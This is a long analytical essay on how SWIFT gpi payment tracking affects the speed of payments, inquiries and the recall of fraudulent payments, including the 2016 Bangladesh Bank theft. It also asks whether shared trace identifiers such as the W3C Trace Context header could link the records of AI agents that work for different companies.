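The drop from the second column to the third shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Income explains 22 per cent alone but adds only 3 per cent to what its closest rival, the number of scientific publications per head, already explains. Publications are not thought to speed up payments, but rich countries have both more publications and faster payments. Of the 75 characteristics, 51 added nothing that some other one did not already explain. The study states that it cannot identify the effect of any single factor, so it can't be used to predict how much faster payments would get if a country relaxed its controls.

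The measure of offline hours has a further weakness. The study had no list of opening times, so it used the longest regular stretch in which a bank confirmed no payments. A bank that credits customers all day and reports once in the evening could look closed when it is open, if the times in its reports are wrong. It is unclear how often this happened.

### What the study can't show

The sample has no payments from before gpi, when banks had no common reference or confirmation of credit. SWIFT could not have timed those payments to the customer's account the way it does now, so a good baseline may not exist. Nilsson and colleagues still write that their results indicate that the gpi service agreement, with its same-day promise, increases speed. I do not see how this follows from data on gpi payments alone, because the large correspondents might have been just as fast without the agreement.

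SWIFT could make a partial comparison, because payments outside gpi have UETRs too. Comparing the in-flight leg on the same routes before and after an intermediary joined gpi would give some evidence of what membership did. The beneficiary leg would be harder to compare, because few banks outside gpi confirmed credits before November 2020.

The sample leaves out unconfirmed payments, which may well have been slower, since banks that had already connected their systems to the Tracker were probably better automated than the rest. The times also exclude any time bank A spent on the firm's order.

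SWIFT supplied the data and one of the paper's four authors. The other three are central bankers, which makes it unlikely that the paper is simply promotion, and its finding that the average payment sits for almost eight hours at the last bank is not flattering to SWIFT's members. But outside researchers cannot rerun the analysis without SWIFT's permission.

### Progress against the G20 targets

In 2021 the G20, a group of large economies, set targets for cross-border payments. By the end of 2027, 75 per cent should reach the recipient within an hour and the rest within one business day. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reports on progress each year.

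The FSB uses actual times from SWIFT for wholesale payments, which it defines as those of 100,000 dollars or more. The FSB's *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025) gives the following first-quarter shares.

| Wholesale payments | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole journey within one hour | 53.8% | 50.6% | 54.6% |
| In-flight leg within one hour | 89.5% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
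| Beneficiary leg within one hour | 60.2% | 56.3% | 61.7% |
| Whole journey within one business day | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.2% |

The dip in 2024 was only apparent. SWIFT had changed how it defines the non-business days it leaves out of the calculation, and the move to ISO 20022 was causing temporary delays because countries switched at different times. This makes 2023 an unreliable baseline for the later years as well.

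The third row matters most for the G20's target because it shows that speeding up intermediary banks would not be enough to reach it. Even if they had taken no time in 2025, at most 61.7 per cent of payments would have arrived within the hour, 13 points short of the target.

The FSB's 2026 progress report on the G20 targets came out in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, 57 per cent of wholesale payments arrived within an hour and 93.9 per cent within a business day. The one-hour share rose 2.4 points that year, and at that pace it would take another seven and a half years to reach 75 per cent. The one-hour share was 74.2 per cent for payments received in North America, 28.8 per cent in Asia-Pacific and 26 per cent in Africa.

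The firm's 10,000 dollars would count as a retail payment, and the FSB's retail figures are much weaker evidence. They come from a commercial data provider, FXC Intelligence, and describe what payment services tell customers before they send money. In 2025 only 2.2 per cent of services for payments between businesses promised arrival within an hour, according to the FSB. The share of payments that actually arrive within an hour is probably higher, since more than half of large payments do so in SWIFT's records, and Nilsson and colleagues found that size hardly affects speed. Many providers may be quoting cautious times. A bank with tracking data could quote the time that payments on a given route usually take.

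Across all types of retail payment except those from consumers to businesses, the share of services promising arrival within an hour fell from 34.2 per cent in 2023 to 32.9 per cent in 2026. The share promising arrival within a business day fell from 74 to 59.8 per cent. Some of the decline is due to changes in the sample, as many providers enter and leave it each year.

Reuters quoted a senior FSB official in October 2025 as saying it was becoming clear that the world would miss the 2027 targets. The FSB (2026) announced in March that it would ask its members for national action plans. In November the FSB again said that national authorities and private firms needed to do the remaining work (*Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary*, 2026).

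### Fast to the bank, slow to the customer

SWIFT's own announcements are more favourable. In *Spotlight on Speed*, from November 2026, SWIFT reports that half of the payments on its network reach the receiving bank within 40 seconds and 75 per cent within ten minutes. SWIFT calls this well ahead of the G20 target, and Varier's newspaper article, *Swift flags domestic payment delays as cross-border transfers get faster*, repeats the comparison. But the G20 target is for money to reach the customer's account, while SWIFT's figures measure only the time to the receiving bank. A payment that reaches bank C in 40 seconds and waits there until the next day therefore counts as fast in SWIFT's figures but misses the G20 target.

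It is also hard to tell whether this part of the journey has got faster since 2020, because the figures cover different sets of payments. In 2020, intermediaries handled 78 per cent of confirmed gpi payments within five minutes. The later figure, 75 per cent within ten minutes, covers the whole network, so the difference doesn't show that payments slowed down.

SWIFT acknowledges the problem at the end of the route. It still puts the last mile, from the receiving bank to the customer's account, at 80 per cent of the average journey time. That percentage doesn't show how long the last mile takes. It is the same for a payment that spends two minutes between banks and eight minutes at the last one as for a payment that spends two hours and eight hours. It would also rise if the banks in the middle got faster and nothing else changed.

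SWIFT studied 40 receiving markets and found that in a third of them the median last mile, the final stage of a payment, took around an hour. About half of the payments in those markets would therefore have missed the one-hour target because of that stage alone. In other markets, some payments were fast and others were much slower.

The two legs differ because the banks handling them work under different conditions. A few large correspondents handle much of the traffic in the middle and can lose it if they are slow. The last leg involves thousands of banks, many of which receive few foreign payments and may process them in batches, and bank A can't bypass a slow one. Bank C also has to follow its own country's rules on documents and capital controls, which the SWIFT rulebook does not change.

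Part of the last mile may also lie outside the bank that SWIFT's figures point to, if that bank forwarded the payment through a domestic system without reporting it. SWIFT recommends "one-leg-out" arrangements, in which a country's instant payment system handles the domestic part of an international payment. Banks using SWIFT's new retail scheme have completed payments from Turkey to Spain in 15 seconds and from Australia to India in 37. SWIFT chose these examples, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of the usual time. PYMNTS's *Swift Helps UK Banks Speed Consumer X-Border Payments* (2026) reports that four large British banks have joined the scheme, which lets senders follow a payment until it arrives.

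### Did inquiries and costs fall?

Tracking should reduce enquiries, since bank A can now look up a payment that once took four messages between banks to trace, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The two figures people quote, both mentioned earlier, are not independent of SWIFT. SWIFT's claim of savings of up to half on handling enquiries gives the best case, and SWIFT did not publish the typical one. Aite Group's 95 per cent fall at one bank counts only questions from customers, who may have stopped calling because they could look up payments themselves, and not questions between banks.

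There seem to be no independent figures to check these claims against. The FSB's indicators do not include inquiries. They were supposed to include the share of providers that tell customers the status of a wholesale payment, which is the service the Tracker was built to provide. Five years after universal confirmations began, the FSB is still looking for a data source for that indicator. SWIFT could fill some of the gap by publishing how many inquiry messages banks sent per thousand payments before and after 2017, though this would miss inquiries made by email or phone.

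Even in SWIFT's best case, the saving per payment is small. McKinsey's 2016 estimate implies that a bank spends two to three dollars per payment on reconciliation, investigation and repair. Halving that would save 1 to 1.50 dollars. The total could matter to a large bank, but its cost per payment would fall by less than 5 per cent.

Customers can't expect to notice much of that. The FSB put the average cost of a payment between businesses at 1.6 per cent in 2025, of which 1.4 points came from the exchange rate and 0.2 from fees. At those averages, a currency conversion would have added about 140 dollars to the cost of the firm's payment, on top of about 20 dollars in fees. gpi requires banks to disclose their fees but does not cap them.

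According to 日本時事新聞, the FSB concluded in 2026 that average retail costs had not changed since 2023. Payments between businesses cost 1.5 per cent in both years, against a target of 1 per cent for retail payments overall. This is weak evidence on whether gpi lowered costs, because the series starts after banks had adopted it and so misses any earlier saving, and the sample includes many providers that don't use SWIFT. It does suggest that several years of better tracking have not been enough to push prices down.

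### What belongs to tracking and what to the rules

The clearest gain from tracking is that banks can find a payment and learn what happened to it, which no service rule could have made possible without a shared reference.

The shared reference also improved the statistics. In the study's example, clients in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia each pay clients in Australia, Bhutan and China through banks in the United States. Without a reference that links the messages, an analyst sees three flows into the United States and three out of it. With the UETR, the analyst sees nine routes and can tell that Argentina is paying China. Measuring how long a payment takes from end to end requires linking the messages, so the finding that the last bank causes most of the delay depends on tracking.

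The speed of payments is harder to attribute to any one cause. The same-day promise is part of the service rules, but SWIFT enforces it with scores calculated from tracking data, so one can't really test the rule separately from the Tracker. The promise also puts the most pressure on intermediaries, which were the fast banks in 2020. That would be expected if the rules worked, but also if the big correspondents had automated their work for their own reasons.

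The evidence that visibility had an effect is weaker after 2020. Between 2023 and 2025, when nearly every bank had to report its credits and could see its own score, the share of wholesale payments that beneficiary banks credited within an hour rose by 1.5 percentage points, and some of that may come from the change in definition. SWIFT told the FSB that the 2025 improvement came from greater automation inside banks and better market practices. In 2026 it pointed to the better data in ISO 20022, new settlement infrastructure and less manual work. Neither explanation mentioned tracking, which SWIFT would have had good reason to mention if it had thought tracking was the cause.

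Tracking may have sped up payments indirectly, since a bank that sees its own delays may decide to automate. But a bank can't fix many of the remaining delays just by knowing about them. A bank in a country with capital controls still has to collect documents. In the FSB's 2026 survey, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, 48 per cent of the responding jurisdictions required some data to stay in the country, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. A customer waiting for money in South Africa can see that the bank has asked for documents, but still has to send them before the money arrives.

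## Can a bank stop a payment once it can see it?

A bank that knows where a payment is knows which bank to ask to stop it. Since the end of 2018, gpi has included a service for these requests, called Stop and Recall. It works best while the payment is still moving between banks. Once the last bank has credited the recipient, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back.

### Why a recall seldom caught up

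Suppose the firm learns, hours after paying, that a fraudster forged the supplier's account details. Before gpi, bank A's cancellation request took the same slow route as an inquiry. Staff at bank B checked whether the payment had left and, if it had, forwarded the request to bank C. SWIFT acknowledged in its 2018 overview that such requests mostly failed to catch up with the payment.

A recall request started later than the payment and moved more slowly, because people passed it along while software processed the payment. A recall could therefore succeed only if something delayed the payment, such as a sanctions check or a missed cut-off time.

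### Stop and Recall, step by step

With the UETR, bank A no longer has to ask each bank in turn:

1. Bank A sends the Tracker a request with the payment's UETR, the service code 002 and a coded reason.
2. The Tracker checks the request and adds the UETR to a Network Cancellation List.
3. The Tracker sends the request to the gpi bank that has the payment, or to the last one known to have had it.
4. If a gpi bank tries to send the payment on over SWIFT, the network refuses the message and returns a code indicating that another bank has asked for a cancellation.
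5. The bank with the payment replies that it has cancelled the payment, that it refuses the request, or that its decision is pending. The Tracker forwards the reply to bank A.
6. The block stays in place until that bank gives a final answer.

The bank must give a first answer on the same business day if the request arrives before its cut-off time, and a final one within ten calendar days. The first answer can be "pending".

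In the earlier example, bank B held the firm's payment for a sanctions check from 09:02 on Monday until 10:15 on Tuesday. If the firm discovers the fraud at 14:00 on Monday, bank A can send the request at once. Even if nobody at bank B reads the request and an employee clears the supplier's name and releases the payment on Tuesday, the network blocks bank B's message to bank C. Bank B then has to find out why, cancel the payment and return the money.

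Bank B can also refuse the request, which lifts the block and lets the payment continue. If bank A asks to stop the wrong payment, a slow answer from bank B could delay the payment to a legitimate supplier by up to ten days.

### Where the block has no effect

SWIFT can only block messages. Bank C credits the supplier with an entry in its own accounts, so SWIFT can't block the payment once the instruction reaches bank C. If bank A sends its stop request at 10:30 on Tuesday, bank C has half an hour to act before it credits the supplier at 11:00, but the rules give it until the end of the day to answer.

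The supplier already has the money at 11:10, but bank C does not confirm this until 11:20, so bank A may think it is stopping a payment when it is asking for a refund.

The distinction also matters in law. Liao, Xiang and Cai, lawyers writing about Chinese law, explain that a remitting bank has not finished its task until the receiving bank credits the money, so a prompt recall works as a revocation and the remitting bank can demand the money back from the receiving bank. Once the money is in the customer's account, a bank typically needs the customer's consent or a legal ground to take it out. SWIFT's *Stop and Recall API*, a page for programmers, states only that the bank will return such funds "in accordance with existing market practices". The 2018 overview does not require bank C to freeze the account while it decides, and a fraudster can empty an account in far less than ten days.

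Three other situations limit the block:

- **Off-network legs.** If bank B has paid bank C through a domestic system on another network, SWIFT cannot refuse the domestic message. Bank B receives the request but has to pursue the money under local procedures.
- **Banks outside gpi.** In 2018 the Tracker delivered requests only to gpi banks, so bank A still had to write to any other bank in the old way. On its 2022 roadmap, SWIFT planned to let banks outside gpi subscribe. They now can, according to the product page SWIFT's *Stop payments in flight and recall the funds quickly*, but they do not have to.
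- **Cover payments.** Bank C receives the customer's instruction directly from bank A, so there is no onward MT 103 to refuse. The service at first handled only customer payments, and SWIFT later ran a pilot to extend it to transfers between banks.

### How much time there is

A bank can stop a payment only if it notices the problem and sends a stop request before the last bank credits the recipient. Suppose the firm needs an hour to notice the problem. In the 2020 data that Nilsson and colleagues studied, a quarter of payments were complete within five minutes and half within 1 hour 38 minutes, so between a quarter and a half would have been too late to stop.

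The FSB's 2025 figures for large payments allow a closer estimate. Within an hour, 88.5 per cent had reached the last bank and 54.6 per cent had reached the customer. The rest of the table is calculated from these two figures by subtraction.

| Position of the payment after one hour | Share of large payments | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| In the customer's account | 54.6% | Nothing; the sender's bank can ask for a refund |
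| At the last bank, not yet credited | 33.9% | The last bank, if it acts in time |
| Still between banks | 11.5% | The network's block |

So after an hour the automatic part of the service can stop at most about one large payment in nine. The FSB's times leave out non-business days, and a payment that arrives on a Friday evening may wait until Monday, so the sender may have more time than the table suggests.

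*Be a hero in the fight against payment fraud* (SWIFT, 2018), an article promoting the Stop and Recall service, describes a company calling its bank in a panic hours after a large payment. But SWIFT (2019) reported that gpi banks credited 75 per cent of payments within six hours and almost all within 24, and Stop and Recall can help less often as gpi makes payments faster.

A bank can sometimes recover a payment days after sending it. SWIFT's *Preventing fraudulent transactions* (2020) describes a Chinese importer that paid a forged shipping bill of 1.15 million dollars on 19 March 2020 and noticed on 24 March. The company called China Minsheng Bank at 22:30 and got the money back in under half an hour. It was mid-afternoon in Spain, where the fraudster had an account, so staff there were probably at work. SWIFT does not explain why the money was still recoverable after five days, when almost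 all payments finish within one. The company may have been lucky that something delayed the payment.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The best-documented failure to recall a payment happened in February 2016, a year before gpi opened. Hackers had obtained a SWIFT operator's login at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, which keeps dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 4 February they sent the New York Fed 35 orders to pay out a total of about 951 million dollars.

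The Fed rejected all 35 because they did not name the next bank in the chain, according to *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation carried by Bangladesh's The Daily Star. The hackers corrected the format and sent them again, and this time five went through automatically. They totaled 101 million dollars, of which 20 million was for an account in Sri Lanka and 81 million for four accounts at one branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila.

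The table gives the main events in Manila time, converted where necessary. Most of the details about RCBC come from internal documents that Reuters reviewed, as reported in *Bangladesh Officials Head to Manila to Seek Recovery of Bank Heist Money* (Toh, 2016).

| Manila time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thu 4 Feb, 22:55 | The first false order reaches the New York Fed |
| Fri 5 Feb, about 06:00 | The Fed's query about 12 of the orders reaches Dhaka, where it is nearly 04:00 on the weekend |
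| Fri 15:16 | Somebody withdraws 22.7 million dollars and deposits it in another account at the same branch |
| Fri 18:27 | RCBC puts a hold on the accounts because staff doubt the transfers |
| Fri about 19:30 | RCBC lifts the hold after the branch manager vouches for the transfers |
| Mon 8 Feb, late | Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC to freeze the money; it is a public holiday in the Philippines |
| Tue 9 Feb, 09:15 | RCBC's settlements department has the first messages |
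| Tue 10:24 | The branch starts paying out the remaining money |
| Tue 10:59 to 11:30 | The settlements department sends the branch four emails asking it to recall or freeze the money |
| Tue 11:35 | The branch has paid out another 58.15 million dollars |

RCBC's staff saw a stop request about 106 hours after the first order. Bangladesh Bank had spent the weekend trying to understand what had happened, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. The four accounts held 68,305 dollars when RCBC replied on Tuesday evening that it had frozen them.

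RCBC said the messages had looked unimportant. The Inquirer's *Dhaka bank sent 3 urgent messages* (2016), a Philippine newspaper report on a Senate hearing, quotes RCBC's head of legal affairs as saying that they arrived in free format, without authentication and at normal priority. Staff had 790 messages to read after the long weekend and read them in order because none was marked as a stop payment. A Philippine central bank official explained that Bangladesh Bank could not have sent an authenticated stop order because it had never dealt with RCBC.

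This explains only some of the delay. RCBC officials also told the Senate that staff did not get to the messages until the evening, but the internal documents show that the settlements department emailed the branch about them before 11:00. Sergio Osmeña, a former senator who led the inquiry, said that only 15.2 million dollars had left before 11:19. About 43 million therefore left at 11:19 or later, at least twenty minutes after the first email.

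By August 2016 Bangladesh Bank had recovered about $18 million of the $81 million. The Inquirer's *WHAT WENT BEFORE* reports that the Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record one billion pesos, and that a court convicted the branch manager of money laundering in January 2019. She asked the court to reverse its decision. Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in New York the following month.

### Which delays would a shared view have shortened?

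Stop and Recall would have helped most on Tuesday morning. Bangladesh Bank could have sent its request through the Tracker without any earlier dealings with RCBC, and RCBC would have received it as a cancellation request, the kind of message its staff said they read first. From 09:15, RCBC's staff had 69 minutes before the branch began paying out the 58 million dollars, and a call to the branch in that time could have saved most of it.

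The Tracker would also have replaced several separate inquiries. On 8 February, Bangladesh Bank asked three intermediaries in New York to stop the transfers, and it complained in an internal document that they responded slowly, according to The Daily Star's *Responses from NY banks were sluggish*. With a shared record, Bangladesh Bank could have seen at once that the money had already reached Manila and that only RCBC could act.

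But even a perfect record would have shown five payments that looked normal. In its *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016), the New York Fed stressed that SWIFT had fully authenticated the instructions. The Tracker follows an order after a bank sends it, so it can't detect that a thief sent the order. Most of the 106 hours passed before anybody asked for a stop, and tracking would have shortened that delay only if somebody in Dhaka had been checking it.

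Bangladesh Bank was supposed to receive notices of its payments. The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* reports the Fed's reply to an American congresswoman, which explained that the Fed sends a notice after each payment it executes and considers the account holder responsible for reading it. But the hackers had sabotaged the bank's systems to keep messages out, and this might also have blocked updates from the Tracker if they had gone to the same computers.

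The network could not have blocked the payments by Friday evening either. RCBC's systems had credited the 81 million dollars automatically once it passed internal checks, according to the Inquirer's *Timeline*. RCBC had doubts that evening and put a hold on the accounts, but lifted it an hour later on the word of the manager whom the court later convicted. Philippine law also prevented banks from freezing stolen funds until somebody filed a criminal case. RCBC's answer on Tuesday evening came too late to help, but it would have met the gpi rule of a first answer on the same business day.

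The Fed's duties were limited too. Its standard contract required it only to "make reasonable efforts" to halt fraudulent payments it had already made, The Express Tribune reported.

Most of the money was saved because people asked questions before anybody was paid. The Fed held back 30 orders worth 850 million dollars after its sanctions screening flagged several of them. According to the Reuters investigation, RCBC's branch was in Jupiter Street, which shares its name with an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions. The 20 million for Sri Lanka came back because the hackers had written "fundation" in the recipient's name, and both Deutsche Bank, as an intermediary, and a Sri Lankan bank asked Bangladesh Bank about it. These two checks protected 870 of the 951 million dollars, and both worked partly by luck.

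SWIFT has since added checks that rely less on luck. Its Payment Controls service monitors a bank's outgoing payments and can alert the bank or block those that look risky. The theft would have been an easy case for it. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January 2016, fewer than two per working day, and none was to an individual. On 4 February the Fed received 35 in about four hours, mostly to individuals. Another service, pre-validation, lets a bank check the recipient's account details before it sends the money. This helps more against errors and forged invoices than against a thief who controls the receiving account.

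### How much banks use the service

In an October 2020 newsletter for software suppliers, SWIFT reported that more than 190 gpi members were successfully sending stop and recall requests. That was about one in six of the 1,085 members then live. The share is low partly because members had to be able to receive and answer requests but did not have to send them through the Tracker. SWIFT had also planned to charge for each request from January 2020. The current product page lists "over 100" institutions using the service, which may be an old figure or a different way of counting.

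"Successfully" here seems to mean that the Tracker accepted the requests. SWIFT has not published how many payments the service stopped or how often banks returned money they had already credited, so the case for the service rests on its design and on examples SWIFT has picked.

Some banks continued to send cancellation requests straight to the next bank. In SWIFT's 2021 case study *Stop and recall*, J.P. Morgan complained that its staff had to handle these requests separately. The bank had needed several months to change its own systems and train staff to trust the new process. Requests sent directly are easy to confuse with those sent through the service. Oracle's *SWIFT Stop and Recall (gSRP) Support* explains that in ISO 20022 the request is a camt.056 message and the reply a camt.029, and that Oracle's software recognises a Stop and Recall request by checking whether it came from the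 Tracker's address. SWIFT plans to make all banks send their cancellation requests through the service, which would remove the direct route, but the change has been postponed to November 2027.

### Investigations without a chase

Most payment problems require more information rather than a cancellation. In the example, bank B needed the supplier's full address, and none of the Tracker's status codes covered that. SWIFT noted in 2018 that a bank might ask a customer for the same information twice.

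SWIFT therefore designed a second service, Case Resolution, which connects banks through the Tracker in the same way as Stop and Recall. Bank B can send a structured question about a payment, identified by its UETR, without the banks in between having to pass it along by hand. The service was live by October 2020. SWIFT now sells it with Stop and Recall as Case Management, which banks outside gpi can also buy.

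Much of the work inside banks has stayed manual, though. Cognizant (2026), a consultancy, describes analysts searching through messages, logs and case records to work out what happened to a payment. It also cites a SWIFT estimate that the industry spends more than 1.6 billion dollars a year investigating delayed payments. Cognizant and SWIFT both sell products for this problem, so they have an interest in a large figure. But the description of manual searching is plausible, because the reason for a delay may be in a sanctions system that only the bank's own staff can open.

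## How much of this would work for a chain of AI agents?

Banks already shared a network and a set of message rules when SWIFT gave them a common reference. Companies whose AI agents deal with one another have several technical standards to choose from, some of which include an identifier that looks a lot like a UETR. We can test how far the similarity goes with a hypothetical order for office chairs.

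### An order for 20 chairs

A company, the buyer, tells its agent to have 20 chairs delivered by Friday. The agent orders them from a marketplace's agent, which asks a furniture maker's agent to pack the chairs and a courier's agent to collect and deliver them. The buyer then pays the marketplace 2,400 euros through its bank.

Suppose the agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol by which one agent delegates work to another. An A2A agent that accepts a job normally opens a "task" with its own ID, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers. The logs might then look like this:

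| Log | What it records | References |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Ordered 20 chairs from the marketplace | M-18 |
| Marketplace | Took the order and engaged the furniture maker and the courier | M-18, F-402, K-77 |
| Furniture maker | Packed 20 chairs for the marketplace | F-402 |
| Courier | Accepted a collection for the marketplace | K-77 |
| Buyer's bank | Paid the marketplace 2,400 euros | A UETR |

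On Friday the chairs don't arrive. The buyer's agent can ask the marketplace about M-18, but the buyer has no reference the courier would recognise and may not know which courier it is. Only the marketplace can connect the three task IDs, just as only bank B could connect the references on the firm's payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a "broken attribution chain" and traces it to records that stay within each organisation.

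If all four companies kept the same reference, anyone with access to their logs could reconstruct the order's history. The payment would still be separate because it has its own reference. The buyer can link the two on its own by creating the UETR, where its bank allows this, and storing it with the order.

### The identifiers that exist

An A2A task ID works much like the old reference in field 20. The agent that receives the job assigns the ID, and the next agent assigns another. A2A also has a context ID, which groups related tasks. A2A's 2025 documentation describes it as optional and generated by the receiving side. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference, a replying agent must include a context ID but needs a task ID only if it opened a task. It can answer a simple request without opening one. None of these descriptions requires the marketplace to pass M-18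 on to the courier.

A closer match to the UETR comes from ordinary web software. Large websites split the work of a single click among many programs, so engineers needed a way to collect the records that belong together, which they call a trace. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defined a header for this that travels with each web request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019) gives this example:

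00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01

The header starts with a two-digit version number. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout. The 16 after that are the parent identifier, which identifies the operation that made this request, so every program replaces it before passing the header on. The last two digits show whether the caller may have kept a record.

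The trace identifier has as many hexadecimal digits as a UETR, so a UETR without its hyphens would be a valid trace identifier. W3C also prefers random identifiers. Programs that receive the header must send it on with their own requests. A program that receives no header creates a new trace identifier, which can hide the loss of an earlier one, just as SWIFT's connecting software can when it adds a random UETR.

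The header joins records but does not specify what they should contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies common names for their contents. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation and identifies its parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as calling an agent or using a tool, with fields for the agent's ID and the conversation's ID. Version 1.41 distinguishes calls to a remote agent from calls to one running locally, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

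Agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools and data. MCP does not need its own trace identifier, because the MCP project has adopted a final rule that W3C's trace fields go in a message's metadata under their usual names. A programmers' note, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, links the rule to the specification release of 28 July 2026.

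The standards are at different stages:

| Standard | Identifiers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| W3C Trace Context | Trace and parent identifiers | Full W3C standard since February 2020; the next version was still a candidate in August 2025 |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Agent and conversation IDs | In development; no official release by 21 August 2026 |
| A2A | Task and context IDs | Version 1.0 since 12 March 2026 |
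| MCP | Carries the W3C identifiers | Final rule |

The dates for Trace Context come from W3C's *Trace Context publication history* and *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025). Wang (2026) reported the missing release in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, and *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on accounting for agent costs, still lists the conventions as in development.

### Do they cross company boundaries?

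They can, since the W3C header works between any two web servers. A2A's guidance for companies, also from 2025, recommends that agents pass it on, but this is much weaker than SWIFT's UETR mandate.

Software support is uneven. *Server Context*, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on the official Ruby toolkit, guarantees that the toolkit leaves incoming trace fields unchanged, but the operator has to connect them to a recording system. Strands Agents, another toolkit, says that with version 1 of the Python MCP package, its tracing covers the server side only if the server runs in the same process as the client. Version 2 of the package passes the trace fields on automatically.

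Aion, a software vendor, has written an A2A extension that sends the W3C fields with each request. In an undated forum reply, Sebastian S. reported seeing no one pass trace context between agents through A2A, but that is one person's impression and may be out of date. It seems safe to conclude only that companies can share a trace identifier and that nobody has shown they routinely do.

Some agents have a reason not to pass on a shared identifier. W3C lets a service replace an incoming trace identifier with a new one to protect privacy, though it considers the privacy risk mostly theoretical and wants vendors to do this as little as possible. The marketplace faces a commercial risk. If the buyer, the furniture maker and the courier all hold the same identifier, they can compare records and perhaps do the next deal without the marketplace. Bank B risks less by passing on a UETR, because the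 firm and its supplier knew each other before the payment.

### Who collects the records?

Each company usually collects its own trace data, with whichever tracing tool it has bought. Ghumare notes in the second part of the A2A guide that a request may pass from an A2A agent through a gateway to MCP servers, and that each layer has its own instrumentation. A common identifier doesn't bring the records together. The W3C working group says that users can't assemble complete traces from different tools partly because trace data has no shared format.

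Aion's extension sends the trace fields to the receiving agent, which does not return them in its answer. The companies are supposed to match their records in a shared logging system. That is easy if one company runs all the agents. But the courier has no obvious reason to write its logs into the marketplace's system, and the furniture maker's competitors may be using that system too.

Tracing tools also discard most records. Keeping them all is expensive at high volume, so W3C mentions methods such as keeping one trace in 100 at random. If the four companies in the example each did this independently, all four would keep records of the same order only once in 100 million orders. The last two digits of the header exist partly to prevent this. The buyer can use them to signal that it is recording and ask the others to do the same. But the others don't have to comply, because a hostile caller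 could otherwise raise another company's costs. The Tracker, by contrast, has an entry for every payment message that SWIFT carries.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a federated design with no central record. Each organisation keeps and signs its own part of the log, and a shared identity layer makes the parts fit together. The buyer would ask the courier for the part of its log that concerns the chairs, and the courier could keep the rest private. But the buyer would need the courier to answer, whereas bank A can look up bank C's report without asking bank C.

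A signature shows who wrote a log, but the courier can still change an entry after a dispute begins and sign the new version. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) addresses this by anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. In one of its scenarios, two organisations disagree about whether an agent's action was authorised, and the goal is for a neutral party to be able to check the record without trusting either of them. Anchoring does not correct an entry that was false when the courier wrote it.

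For confidentiality, the architecture proposed in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) puts only short identifiers, much like the UETR, in the header. These point to evidence in protected stores.

### The relay arithmetic

If each company has a chance p of passing the reference on correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that n companies in a row all do so is pⁿ.

| Companies that must relay | If each relays 90% of the time | If each relays 99% of the time |
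|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

Payments do well in this calculation because their chains are short. They pass through just over one intermediary on average, so close to nine in ten would keep their UETR even if banks copied it only 90 per cent of the time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agent actions whose chains cross four or five trust boundaries, so that no single organisation can assemble or check the whole chain. A chain that crosses five boundaries has six parties, and the four in the middle have to pass the information on. If each did so 90 per cent of the time, about 66 per cent of such chains would stay unbroken.

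Branching creates more chances to lose the reference. In the example the marketplace is the only relay, but it has to copy the reference into two messages. If its software drops one message in ten at random, the furniture maker and the courier both receive the reference 81 per cent of the time. If the software has a fault that affects every message, neither receives it, and the buyer's trace ends at the marketplace.

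No one seems to have published a relay rate for agents of different companies. The nearest measurements come from inside a single company. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), many of whom work for TikTok, studied the services behind a major short-video platform. In a snapshot from July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services had at least one point where the work continued but the trace information was lost. Users still got their results, so ordinary tests missed the losses, which occurred mostly at handovers that the standard software did not recognise, such as custom queues.

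The team built an AI agent to find and repair these breaks. It replays a request, compares the result with an idle service to see which work the request caused, searches the code for where the information was lost, and replays the request after the repair. Over 112 days the break rate fell from 20.12 to 8.55 per cent, so the problem remained even though the company owned all the code and could replay any request. This rate concerns calls between programs, so it can't simply replace the 10 per cent loss in the table.

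The buyer could not use the same method because it can't replay the courier's work or edit the furniture maker's software. On SWIFT, a payment message without a UETR is always an error, but the buyer could not be sure that a missing reference was a mistake. When Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to start a new trace, only 15.6 per cent were requests that had lost their trace information. More than half were legitimate, such as scheduled jobs that no user had asked for.

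### Why a tree needs a parent identifier

The Tracker can put the steps of a payment in order without a parent identifier, because each message names its sender and receiver, and the money moves in a line. Suppose instead that the furniture maker has only 12 chairs. The marketplace's agent orders the other eight from a second maker and books the courier twice. The full trace might look like this, with the long identifiers replaced by numbers:

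| Step | Company | What happened | Parent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | Ordered 20 chairs | None |
| 2 | Marketplace | Arranged 12 chairs | 1 |
| 3 | Marketplace | Arranged 8 chairs | 1 |
| 4 | First maker | Packed 12 chairs | 2 |
| 5 | Courier | Delivered a load | 2 |
| 6 | Second maker | Packed 8 chairs | 3 |
| 7 | Courier | Reported a failed collection | 3 |

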